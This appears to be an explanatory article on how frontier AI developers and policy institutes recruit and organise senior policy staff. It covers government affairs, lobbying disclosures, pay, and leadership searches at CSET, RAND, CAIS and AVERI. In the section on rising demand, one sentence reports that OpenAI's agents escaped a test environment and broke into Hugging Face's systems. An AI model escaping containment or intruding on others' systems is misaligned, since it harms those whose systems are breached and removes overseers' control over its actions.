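# Senior hiring into AI policy roles at frontier developers and think tanks

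## What senior AI policy roles are and how they arose

Senior AI policy roles are jobs in which experienced people work on laws governing artificial intelligence, the limits that companies set for themselves, and the research behind both. Some of these jobs are at frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Others are at policy institutes (think tanks), which are non-profit or university bodies that research public policy and advise governments. Public agencies, advocacy groups and foundations employ a smaller number of people in these roles. AI policy has been a recognisable line of work for about ten years.

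These employers compete for much the same people: lawyers, former officials, security specialists and research managers who also understand the technology well enough to be useful. A senior hire is someone recruited from that group to lead a team, a portfolio or a whole organisation, usually after ten or more years of relevant work. For example, Anthropic named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief* lists his earlier roles as justice of the California Supreme Court, special assistant in Barack Obama's White House and head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. A senior hire may not manage anyone. For one of its Washington posts, OpenAI wants an "experienced leader" who will run a portfolio as an individual contributor.

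### Five kinds of job

Job titles are a poor guide to this work, because "policy" at a developer can mean lobbying Congress, writing the company's own rules on dangerous capabilities, or deciding how a chatbot should treat a child. A better guide is what the holder does in a week and who can overrule them.

**Government affairs** is the work of representing an organisation to lawmakers and officials, including registered lobbying. At OpenAI, the Global Affairs team does this work. Its purpose, according to OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs*, is to build relationships with public officials, bring their views back into the company and help shape regulation and industry standards. The job in OpenAI's *National Security Lead, State and Local Government* involves drafting policy briefs and strategy memos, answering inquiries, tracking what the states are doing, and travelling the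 country to meet state officials and the leaders of large cities. The amount of work follows the legislative calendar. *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) connected the company's growth in this area to bipartisan efforts across the United States to regulate AI. A month later, Anthropic was preparing to advise candidates for the 2028 presidential election (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*).

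The company's top executives can overrule anyone in government affairs. Even Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. A government affairs lead who dislikes the company's position on a bill can argue against it in the office but has to defend it outside. This is the main reason people in the field distinguish lobbying from the next kind of work, even where the same department does both.

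**Frontier policy** concerns severe risks from advanced AI and the rules that a developer sets for itself. One example of such rules is Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. Anthropic has advertised a role on its Product Public Policy team whose holder leads the policy side of every major model release and turns the Responsible Scaling Policy into frameworks for transparency legislation. The holder also handles policy discussions about Claude's Constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The job therefore involves working with both the teams preparing a model and the officials who may one day regulate it.

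Executives, who answer to a board, decide whether a release goes ahead, not the person in charge of its policy side. Anthropic has an additional layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose independent trustees, as Anthropic describes them, oversee the company and elect members of its board. Cuéllar had been a trustee since January 2026 and stepped down to take his new post. He formally moved from a position above management to one within it, although he may well have more daily influence there.

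**National-security partnerships** connect a developer with the agencies that test its models or want to use them. OpenAI's *National Security Cyber Evaluation Lead*, for example, reports to the Head of National Security Policy and handles relations with the US agencies that test what AI systems can do in cyber operations. The lead agrees with them on each test's scope and timetable, the government's access, what information the two sides share and how to communicate the findings. OpenAI prefers candidates who already hold a top-secret clearance. But the company's technical leaders will often be responsible for designing, running and interpreting the tests, so the policy lead manages the relationship and has much less say over the result. The agencies control access to anything classified.

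Anthropic has a comparable but more technical post, the *Technical Policy Lead for Government and Third-Party Safety Partnerships*. The holder connects five of the company's teams (policy, legal and three technical ones) with the government institutes and outside evaluators that examine its models. The post could as easily count as frontier policy, and the boundary between the two categories is loose at both companies.

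**Ethics or responsible-AI work** deals mostly with harm that current AI systems cause to their users or to people on whom others use them. Anthropic's notice for a *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms* covers child safety, user well-being, harmful manipulation and election integrity. The person appointed will spend as much time developing the leads for each area as on policy questions. OpenAI's *Human Rights & Responsible Deployment Lead (National Security)* belongs to OpenAI for Government, which helps American and allied institutions, including defence and intelligence agencies, adopt the company's products. The lead therefore has to raise objections among colleagues whose job is to get the products adopted. Whoever runs the product or the customer relationship is most likely to overrule an ethics lead, and some developers have dissolved their ethics teams altogether.

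**Policy research at an institute** is the slowest of these jobs and offers the most freedom, though nobody has to act on the resulting papers. Its holders write papers, supervise younger researchers and brief officials. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which has offices in London and Washington, describes its researchers as giving knowledge and assistance to decision-makers in government, industry and civil society. An institute's director can stop a paper from being published, but a company executive can't. In the longer run, a funder can also decline to renew a grant, which matters a good deal where one foundation provides most of the funding.

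### From a communications job to a field

Policy roles at developers began, roughly, with Jack Clark, a journalist who left Bloomberg News to join OpenAI when it was less than a year old. *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company* (Roush, 2016) reported the move on 16 August. Clark barely counted as a senior hire on the definition above, since he had spent two years at Bloomberg and 19 months at The Register, a technology news site, and had freelanced and written for ZDNet before that. OpenAI's *Team update*, which otherwise listed only researchers and engineers, introduced him as Strategy and Communications Director and said that he would help with community outreach, policy, communications and strategy.

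Clark still had his original title when he appeared before a House committee in April 2018, but the biography that the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published for the hearing listed his focus as AI policy and strategy. By February 2019 he was OpenAI's Policy Director, and his policy colleagues included Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage. In an interview the three recorded that month, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, Clark called himself a translator and said he spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. He said technology companies usually sent a lobbyist or former politician to talk to officials while the engineers stayed at head office, so neither side knew enough. He met officials himself and talked about where the technology might go over the next four to five years. This is a fair early description of frontier policy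 work, and it explains why employers still ask for people who understand both the technology and policymaking.

The interview took place on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually coherent text, and said it would withhold the full version for fear of misuse. Brundage pointed out that researchers had withheld results before. He considered it new that OpenAI explicitly gave misuse as its reason and explained the decision publicly, hoping other laboratories would adopt the practice.

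The GPT-2 decision is an example of what people mean by safety-minded, which is giving real weight in one's job to preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It also shows how hard this quality is to judge from outside. Clark compared the announcement to a lawn-mower maker leading its publicity with the news that its mower leaks a little oil, and he acknowledged that OpenAI partly wanted to see what would happen if it talked to the press about that side of its work. The announcement was probably part caution and part clever communications. No study measures safety-mindedness well, so any claim about how many safety-minded people a developer employs rests on somebody's judgement.

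DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, took another route and set up a research unit. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) announced the unit on 3 October 2017. The unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. It would conduct and fund research across disciplines, with guidance from outside Fellows. According to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017), it had eight staff, with hopes of tripling that within a year, and came after criticism of DeepMind over its use of health data. Verity Harding, one of its two heads, had previously led public policy for Google's European business, so a developer was already filling an ethics post from government affairs.

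Outside the companies, two institutes did much to shape the field. GovAI published its first research agenda in 2018, and its 2026 job notice, *Talent Program Manager*, credits that agenda with helping to define AI governance as a subject. This is GovAI's own assessment, though few people in the field would dispute 2018 as a starting point. On 28 February 2019, *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser, 2019) announced a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The grant came from Open Philanthropy, which now operates as Coefficient Giving. CSET's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. In Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown*, he said CSET was starting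 with AI because "the demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply."

Matheny was talking about field capacity, the amount of competent AI policy work that all employers, in and out of government, can do together. CSET's launch both moved existing capacity and added to it. Matheny had already co-chaired the federal task force that wrote the 2016 national plan for AI research, so his appointment mostly moved an experienced person from one employer to another. But the grant could pay analysts who would otherwise have worked on something else, and to the extent that CSET hired such people, the field's capacity grew.

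GovAI made a similar but narrower complaint in a 2026 notice. It said that much of what the field needs most is experienced people, such as research supervisors, research managers and policy advisers, who often have the skills but lack a background in AI governance and a clear way in. Both Matheny and GovAI had an interest in the answer, since he was launching an institute and GovAI was recruiting someone to run talent programmes, but both were also speaking as employers trying to hire.

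The nearest thing to a census of the field, which was small in these years, is in the *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021), an annual compilation of data on AI from Stanford University. The report tracked AI policy papers published in 2019 and 2020 by organisations with a base or a sizeable presence in the United States. It counted any report, brief or blog post that dealt with a specific issue and made clear recommendations. Its list has 42 organisations: 27 think tanks and academic centres, nine civil society groups and associations, and six firms. (The appendix gives the total as 36, which matches the list without the firms.) Most of the 27 were general institutes such as Brookings, the Heritage Foundation and the Urban Institute, for which AI was one subject among dozens. CSET and New York University's AI Now Institute were among the few that existed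 mainly to study AI. OpenAI was not on the list, and neither was GovAI, which was British.

The number of organisations therefore overstates the number of people who worked on AI policy full time, and the list leaves out everyone inside government. Zhang and colleagues found that the papers mainly covered innovation, international security and industry regulation, while ethics, privacy and safety were mostly secondary topics. The Congress that sat from January 2019 to January 2021 dealt with 173 pieces of legislation that concerned AI or contained language about it, and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members, published 243 reports that mentioned it. Those figures support Matheny's point about demand.

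The employers also overlapped, so one person could work for a developer, an institute and the body that measured them both. Clark was a co-director of the AI Index in the year it drew up this list. According to CSET's profile page, *Jack Clark*, he was also a non-resident fellow of CSET, one of the institutes on the list, and by then he had left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. He now heads The Anthropic Institute, the company's unit for research on the social and economic effects of AI, according to the Mexican magazine Expansión.

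### Who employs senior policy staff today

More kinds of employers hire for these roles than in 2021. The largest addition is government agencies that test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Britain and the United States began setting up the first of these in 2023, and the agencies recruit from the same pool of candidates as the developers whose models they test.

| Employer | Examples | What senior policy staff mostly do there |
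|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Government affairs, frontier policy, national-security partnerships, responsible-AI work |
| Policy institutes | CSET, GovAI, RAND, Carnegie Endowment, Brookings | Write and supervise research, brief officials |
| Government testing bodies | UK AI Security Institute, US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Arrange access to models, turn test results into advice for ministers and agencies |
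| Advocacy groups | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Future of Privacy Forum, Algorithmic Justice League | Campaign, comment on bills, organise coalitions |
| Funders | Coefficient Giving | Decide which institutes and training programmes receive money |

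## How frontier developers organise and pay for policy work

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a chief global affairs officer, who is in charge of the company's dealings with governments, but the two companies divide the work below that role differently. At older technology companies, AI is one of many subjects handled by a government affairs department that existed long before ChatGPT.

### Reporting lines

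Chris Lehane, a longtime political operative, holds the post at OpenAI, where he leads the Global Affairs team. He also helped design the company's broader proposals. Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* describes an OpenAI paper on industrial policy that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and suggests responses such as tax reform or a four-day working week. Congress is unlikely to pass such measures. Axios argues that companies can publish these ideas knowing this and still claim that they warned Washington.

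Two other OpenAI teams work on policy. Sasha Baker, a former Pentagon official, heads national-security policy. Strategic Futures reports to the chief strategy officer rather than the company's top lobbyist.

In September 2026 OpenAI added three people to Global Affairs to work on state policy. Jessica Schumer, who ran Amazon's public policy work in New York and is the daughter of the Senate minority leader, covers the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who once worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, came from Meta's public policy staff to cover the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan leads work on state cyber defence after more than twenty years in cybersecurity and public policy, including at Palo Alto Networks and the National Governors Association. Lehane calls his strategy "reverse federalism", meaning that if several large states adopt similar rules, those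 rules become a national standard in practice, whatever Congress does. According to Curi, OpenAI has already influenced the AI transparency laws of California and New York.

OpenAI seems to have chosen the first two for their knowledge of a region's politics and their experience in a large company's policy department. Only MacLellan has a background close to the severe risks that frontier policy deals with. Such hiring is normal for government affairs, but it means a growing policy team isn't necessarily gaining safety-minded staff.

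Anthropic's equivalent post, held by Cuéllar, is newer. He is in charge of policy, strategic international engagement and government relationships worldwide. Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, presumably works under him. Heck, formerly of the payments company Stripe and Barack Obama's National Security Council, had already been expanding Anthropic's presence in Washington. Legal Business' *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role* reported that Jeffrey Bleich, the general counsel, had left that post to become an international special envoy. Elena Leichty, who had been at the company since 2023, replaced him.

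Cuéllar reports to Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes who holds power above her. An entity made up of the co-founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust will generally elect a majority of the directors. Clark, who runs The Anthropic Institute, is a co-founder and so will share in that vote. Few people in similar jobs elsewhere have comparable voting power, although access to a company's leaders doesn't by itself give policy staff a say over products.

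Google, Meta and Microsoft lobby on a much broader range of issues than OpenAI. In the first quarter of 2026, Meta also lobbied on data privacy, encryption and cross-border data flows, and Microsoft on tax, digital trade and software patents, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). OpenAI lobbied that quarter on AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure, all close to its own business.

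Google DeepMind's share of Google's policy work is hard to see from outside. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a total for Google that combines Google LLC, Google Client Services and Google Cloud, with no separate entry for DeepMind. Readers can't tell from such figures how much Google spends on lobbying about frontier models.

### Federal lobbying, quarter by quarter

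The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the US federal government to report every quarter what they spent, what they lobbied about and who did the lobbying. The spending figure is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

A table on Legilist puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025. Its quarterly spending passed $1 million that summer, then slipped to $840,000 at the end of the year before rising sharply in 2026. OpenAI reported $560,000 for the first quarter of 2025, more than Anthropic, but a year later Anthropic reported more than OpenAI.

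| Company | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | nearly $2 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1 million | $1.2 million | $1.53 million |
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million | $5.9 million |

Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the third-quarter amounts for the two AI companies. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) gives Meta's third-quarter amount, the highest of any large technology company.

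Anthropic spent about $5.6 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Meta spent roughly four and a half times as much as Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, but less than three times as much in the third. Meta's total also includes lobbying on child safety and privacy, so the gap in spending on AI lobbying alone may be smaller.

One widely reported total for third-quarter lobbying spending looks too high. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia had together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. The companies' own filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributed the gap to accounting methods, because Nvidia uses a definition from the tax code and the other two use the one in the lobbying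 law. Different definitions make the companies harder to compare, but they can't explain why the reported total differs from the sum of the filings.

A more likely reason is that POGO added the income that outside lobbying firms reported from the same clients. A company's own total should already include what it pays those firms, so adding their income would count some money twice. The lower figures also show a rise of about a quarter.

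The Congress-tracking site Legis1 counted four in-house lobbyists and three outside firms working for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Anthropic's filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed seven in-house lobbyists (Anthropic, 2026). All three newcomers had worked in Congress, one until January 2026, and another had been the White House's liaison to the Senate.

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists the same seven names, but spending rose by around $400,000. It is therefore an unreliable guide to headcount. Part of the increase may be a full quarter's pay for people who joined partway through the previous quarter.

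### How many lobbyists work on AI

The best-known count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched the lobbying disclosures held by the Clerk of the House of Representatives for 2020 to 2025. They counted a lobbyist as working on AI if a disclosure mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in the year. They also searched for variations of those words and for a few other terms, such as "large language model" and "facial recognition".

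On that definition, 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists. The number stayed around 1,300 from 2020 to 2022, then rose to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,101 in 2024. The number of organisations paying for this work grew from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025. Because one lobbyist often has several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 in 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. Corporations or their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 2025 pairs.

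Most of these people aren't AI specialists. Someone who spent the year on hospital payments and raised AI in one meeting counts the same as someone who worked only on AI. Lobbyists for the software company Intuit (51) outnumbered those for Amazon (48), which is hard to explain unless many of them touched on AI only in passing. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. These client totals can include lobbyists from outside firms, so they aren't comparable with Anthropic's seven employees.

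The search also misses people. As Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge, a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" may well have been working on data centres. The count is therefore a good measure of how many lobbyists now need to know something about AI, but not of how many are experts in it. Public Citizen favours regulation, and its report's claim that the surge has "effectively throttled" federal rules goes beyond the data. Congress was also failing to pass technology laws when the number of AI lobbyists was flat.

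### What the filings leave out

A federal filing names only registered lobbyists. Under the 1995 Act, an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for the company doesn't have to register, which is presumably why Heck, who runs Anthropic's public policy, isn't among the seven. People who write a developer's safety rules, brief officials on a model's test results or publish research for Clark's institute will seldom reach that threshold either. Filings therefore give a fair picture of government affairs work but show almost no frontier policy work.

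Federal lobbying reports also leave out state-level work. OpenAI's regional leads, who work with governors and state legislators, could be busy all year without adding to the company's federal total. States have their own disclosure systems, which record different information. A California form that OpenAI (2026) signed in January lists the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee that the company sponsors and that would not appear in a federal lobbying report.

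Disclosed lobbying figures also leave out advice that stops short of lobbying. Bloomberg Government estimated that clients paid Washington lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, but warned that this was only a fraction of the money spent on influence. It gave the example of TurbineOne, a defence company that uses Forbes Tate Partners for its AI messaging. Forbes Tate isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody has to disclose the fees. The $130 million is also too high in one respect, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue. If a client paid for help on both taxes and AI, the estimate may include the whole fee.

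The largest sums go to elections. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given $40 million in two donations to Public First Action, a super PAC, which may spend unlimited amounts on campaigns as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. That is about seven times what Anthropic reported for federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting the New York assemblyman Alex Bores in one race, but he lost to a candidate helped by a super PAC with links to OpenAI.

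OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the biggest funders of that rival group, Leading the Future, according to Bloomberg Government. They gave another $25 million to a super PAC that supports Donald Trump. This is the Brockmans' own money, so accounts of OpenAI's spending don't include it.

James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation because it hinders their competitors. Some members of Congress suspect the same of Anthropic. The spending doesn't show whether they are right, because a company that sincerely wanted stricter rules could support the same candidates as one that wanted to burden its rivals.

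Anthropic is building a team to deal with presidential candidates. Its Political Programs lead will map the likely candidates in both parties, offer them and their advisers education on AI policy "on equal terms", and prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations. The work also covers party platforms, the conventions and the handover to a new administration, and the team will run the company's political funding programme.

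Experts Forlini interviewed found the arrangement unusual. Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, said that companies normally deal with campaigns through their government affairs staff, and that he hadn't seen anything so formal. He thought it was an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. The company plainly wants to shape regulation, but preventing it would be an odd aim because the company campaigns for federal rules. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy consultancy, saw the arrangement as the start of a relationship with whoever is in the White House in 2029.

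More awkwardly, the same team will offer political candidates neutral education and manage political money. Even if Anthropic keeps the two activities separate, candidates will know that one team runs both.

### Why demand rose

Lawmakers have given these teams more work. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm. State legislatures have moved faster. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that attempts to bar states from regulating AI, but efforts to override state laws have repeatedly failed, so developers have to follow both Congress and many state legislatures. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI is promoting its proposals in the states because they have a better chance there, especially in an election year. Anthropic has backed state transparency bills while calling for a single federal standard.

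A federal agency's decision can hurt a developer faster than a bill can. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took models offline and rushed to negotiate, Axios reported. The department lifted the restrictions on two models at the end of that month. Anthropic listed only Congress and the White House Office as places it lobbied in the first quarter, then added the Commerce and Treasury departments for the second. A company in that position needs one of the few people outside government who know how an export licence works and whom to call about it.

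The dispute with the Pentagon lasted longer. Anthropic refused to allow the military to use its tools in certain offensive operations, and in March the Department of Defense designated the company a "supply chain risk". In its next two quarterly filings, Anthropic reported lobbying on procurement, supply-chain risk and its acceptable use policy, but neither filing lists the Pentagon among the places it contacted. The company took its case to Congress, the White House and court. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors, lists a 27 August ruling that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

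Anthropic's quarterly lobbying spending had already quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, so the dispute probably accelerated growth that was coming anyway.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Infobae reported that OpenAI's third-quarter lobbying of Congress, the White House and several departments then covered cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models, frameworks for safety oversight, and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Developers risk breaking competition law if they warn each other about a dangerous capability or agree on precautions, so they need lawyers who understand both AI safety and competition law.

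On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised the White House to adopt internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. The promise isn't legally enforceable, but somebody at each company has to write the controls and deal with the auditors.

The last source of demand is the stock market. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article that draws on Politico, lists the specific risks as investigations, selective enforcement, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, and visa decisions that could affect employees.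 Anthropic lists the Pentagon separately among its risk factors, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The risk factors show that Anthropic considers its relations with government important enough to warn shareholders about. They don't show that it expects these things to happen, because lawyers write risk factors partly to protect a company from lawsuits. According to CzechCrunch's *OpenAI se topí ve ztrátách, Anthropic mu byznysově utíká* (2026), Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share in November, which would value it at $1.26 trillion to $1.41 trillion. A small change in how investors judge its standing in Washington could be worth far more than its lobbying budget. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027.

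### Headcount and pay

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to its prospectus, as cited by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The second-quarter filing names seven lobbyists, or about one for every 750 employees. The whole policy staff is certainly larger, for the reasons given above, but most of its members don't appear in public figures.

Anthropic's lobbying team is clearly not small for lack of money. According to thezvi, the company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Its reported lobbying spending was about $1 for every $8,000 of that revenue. Anthropic could pay for dozens more lobbyists with little effect on its finances. It may be unable to find enough suitable people, or it may not want a larger team, since a few lobbyists with good contacts can achieve more than a large group. The spending figures are consistent with either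 explanation.

The filings also don't show what a policy job pays. Anthropic's $1.56 million for the first quarter works out to about $223,000 for each of its seven lobbyists, but this isn't a salary, because the total should include fees to outside firms and covers only the part of each person's time that counts as lobbying.

Developers also pay employees partly in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay came to $2.6 billion across the company in the third quarter of 2026, according to CzechCrunch. Anthropic's employees hold shares too, and some have pledged theirs to charity. A policy institute has no shares to give, so it can't match this part of the offer even when it can match the salary.

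Shares also create a conflict of interest. Once Anthropic is listed, decisions by the officials a policy lead meets will affect the value of any Anthropic stock he or she owns. Lobbyists at any listed company have the same conflict, but it is sharper for frontier policy staff, whose work includes telling officials what could go wrong with their employer's own models.

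## How think tanks and policy institutes find their senior people

A founder or funder usually decides what a policy institute is for, and then somebody approaches a person they already know as a possible leader, or a board runs a search. These two steps often happen together. CSET, for example, already had Jason Matheny lined up as director when Open Philanthropy announced its founding grant. The leader brings authority from an earlier job, which a new institute badly needs because officials have little other reason to take its calls.

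### A founder with his own remit

Miles Brundage, a policy colleague of Clark's at OpenAI in 2019, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). He led OpenAI's Policy Research and AGI Readiness teams, according to *Miles Brundage*, a profile page from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks.) He left OpenAI in October 2024 after seven years, co-founded AVERI in 2025 and launched it publicly on 15 January 2026.

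Brundage founded AVERI and leads it himself, so the institute didn't have to search for a leader. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he described it as the culmination of what he had learned in 14 years of working on AI policy. It aims to have outside auditors check frontier developers' claims about safety and security, using information that the companies don't publish. AVERI will research and promote such audits and run a few pilots, but it doesn't plan to become an auditing firm.

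His years at OpenAI gave him much of his argument and the standing to make it. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, quoted him as saying that the companies "kind of write their own rules." He wrote the institute's launch paper with more than 30 researchers and governance experts, so its credibility doesn't depend only on his reputation.

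Staffing the audits will be harder than finding AVERI a director. Auditors need both technical and governance knowledge, and Kahn noted that the few people who have both often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. Brundage proposes assembling teams whose members each have some of the skills needed: someone from an accounting firm, a computer security tester, someone from a safety non-profit and perhaps an academic. That seems sensible, although each team will still need a leader.

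### A new president and a new Washington office

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit, does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. In June 2026 it filled two newly created senior posts.

The first role, president of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), went to Devin Kim. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes him as an early employee of xAI, where he led work on research infrastructure and on tools for post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. He was previously an engineer at Scale AI, which supplies data to developers. Neither was a policy job, but as president he will lead CAIS's research and strategy and its work with policymakers and national-security officials. Dan Hendrycks, who remains executive director, said Kim had built frontier systems and could explain them to people outside the technical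 community.

CAIS did not say whether it had considered anyone else. An organisation that creates a post can write it around a person it already wants, and CAIS may have done so here.

The second post was head of the Frontier Security Institute, a new CAIS body in Washington set up to connect AI developers with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Isaac "Ike" Harris, its executive director, spent 23 years as a US Navy officer and commanded a destroyer. He then advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security, worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and became a vice president at Exiger, a private company. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, is a former acting Secretary of Commerce, and the research director, Aaron Frank, came from RAND.

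CAIS listed no earlier work on AI safety for Harris or Pelter. It evidently chose them because they know how defence and commerce officials work, and its own staff can presumably supply the knowledge of AI risk. The arrangement depends on staff in the two offices talking to each other, since a retired naval commander can get a meeting at the Pentagon and still not know which of a developer's safety claims to doubt.

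Growing institutes need managers as well as researchers, and managers can come from almost any background. On 29 June the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Phil Lau, a former head of operations at Google, as vice president of operations. It had also recently hired a head of public engagement.

### A formal search at RAND

When RAND changed leaders in 2022, it had about 1,770 employees and received nearly $350 million a year in grants and contracts, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. RAND (2022) reported that a search committee reviewed nearly 200 people and consulted staff, clients, grantmakers and donors before the board of trustees chose Matheny. He took over on 5 July.

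By then Matheny had directed IARPA and CSET, led White House policy on technology and national security, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Michael Leiter, the board's chair, also praised his keen reading of RAND's work while in government. The board had searched widely and chosen one of the best-known people in the field. The search was probably still worth running, if only because staff and clients could see that the board had compared him with others.

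His remit went beyond AI. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) lists his first priorities as strengthening democracies, preventing technological disaster and countering the declining role of facts in American politics. RAND moved into AI partly through existing staff. Michael Mazarr, a long-standing national-security researcher, recalled in RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era* (2026) that RAND had brought him and several colleagues into the subject about two and a half years earlier. An institute of RAND's size can therefore fill senior AI policy roles without hiring, by moving people who already know how to write for generals and ministers.

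RAND also hires from government in the usual way. Matan Chorev, who runs its division covering AI, biological threats and geopolitics, was second in command of the State Department's policy planning staff. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) he calls himself "a strategic planner by training." Like Harris, he brings experience of government and leaves much of the technical knowledge to colleagues.

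### Part-time posts

Institutes supplement their senior staff with people who have jobs elsewhere. A senior fellow is normally an established expert who writes under the institute's name. A visiting fellow joins for a limited period, and a non-resident fellow works mainly somewhere else. Institutes use these titles loosely, and a non-resident fellow may write a paper every month or contribute little beyond their name.

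Brundage is a non-resident senior fellow at the Institute for Progress while he runs AVERI. He also advises RAND and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and belongs to two AI governance groups. A count of senior AI policy people based on institutes' staff pages would include him several times. A few hours of his time may be worth more to the institutes than a full-time junior researcher, and he gains readers and contacts.

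Dean Ball has taken even more of these posts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025) announced in August 2025 that he was returning to the think tank directly from the White House science office, where he had helped draft Donald Trump's AI Action Plan. In March 2026 the Heritage Foundation named him a visiting fellow, according to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser* (2026). METR's *Dean Ball* lists him as an adviser to METR, which measures what AI models can do, and as a policy fellow at Fathom, one of AVERI's funders. AVERI also named him as an adviser.

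Ball then went to OpenAI in July 2026 to lead Strategic Futures and stayed at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) as a non-resident fellow. Graves and Bodach, who run FAI, called the change "closer to an expansion of our relationship than an exit" in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026).

Ball's OpenAI team works on proposals for legislation. If he writes about the same bills in his role as an FAI fellow, FAI's name will appear on work by someone whose main employer has a stake in the result. Disclosure deals with most of this problem, and FAI announced that he holds both roles. But FAI's other researchers may also hesitate to criticise a colleague's company, and disclosure does less about that because outsiders would never know which papers went unwritten.

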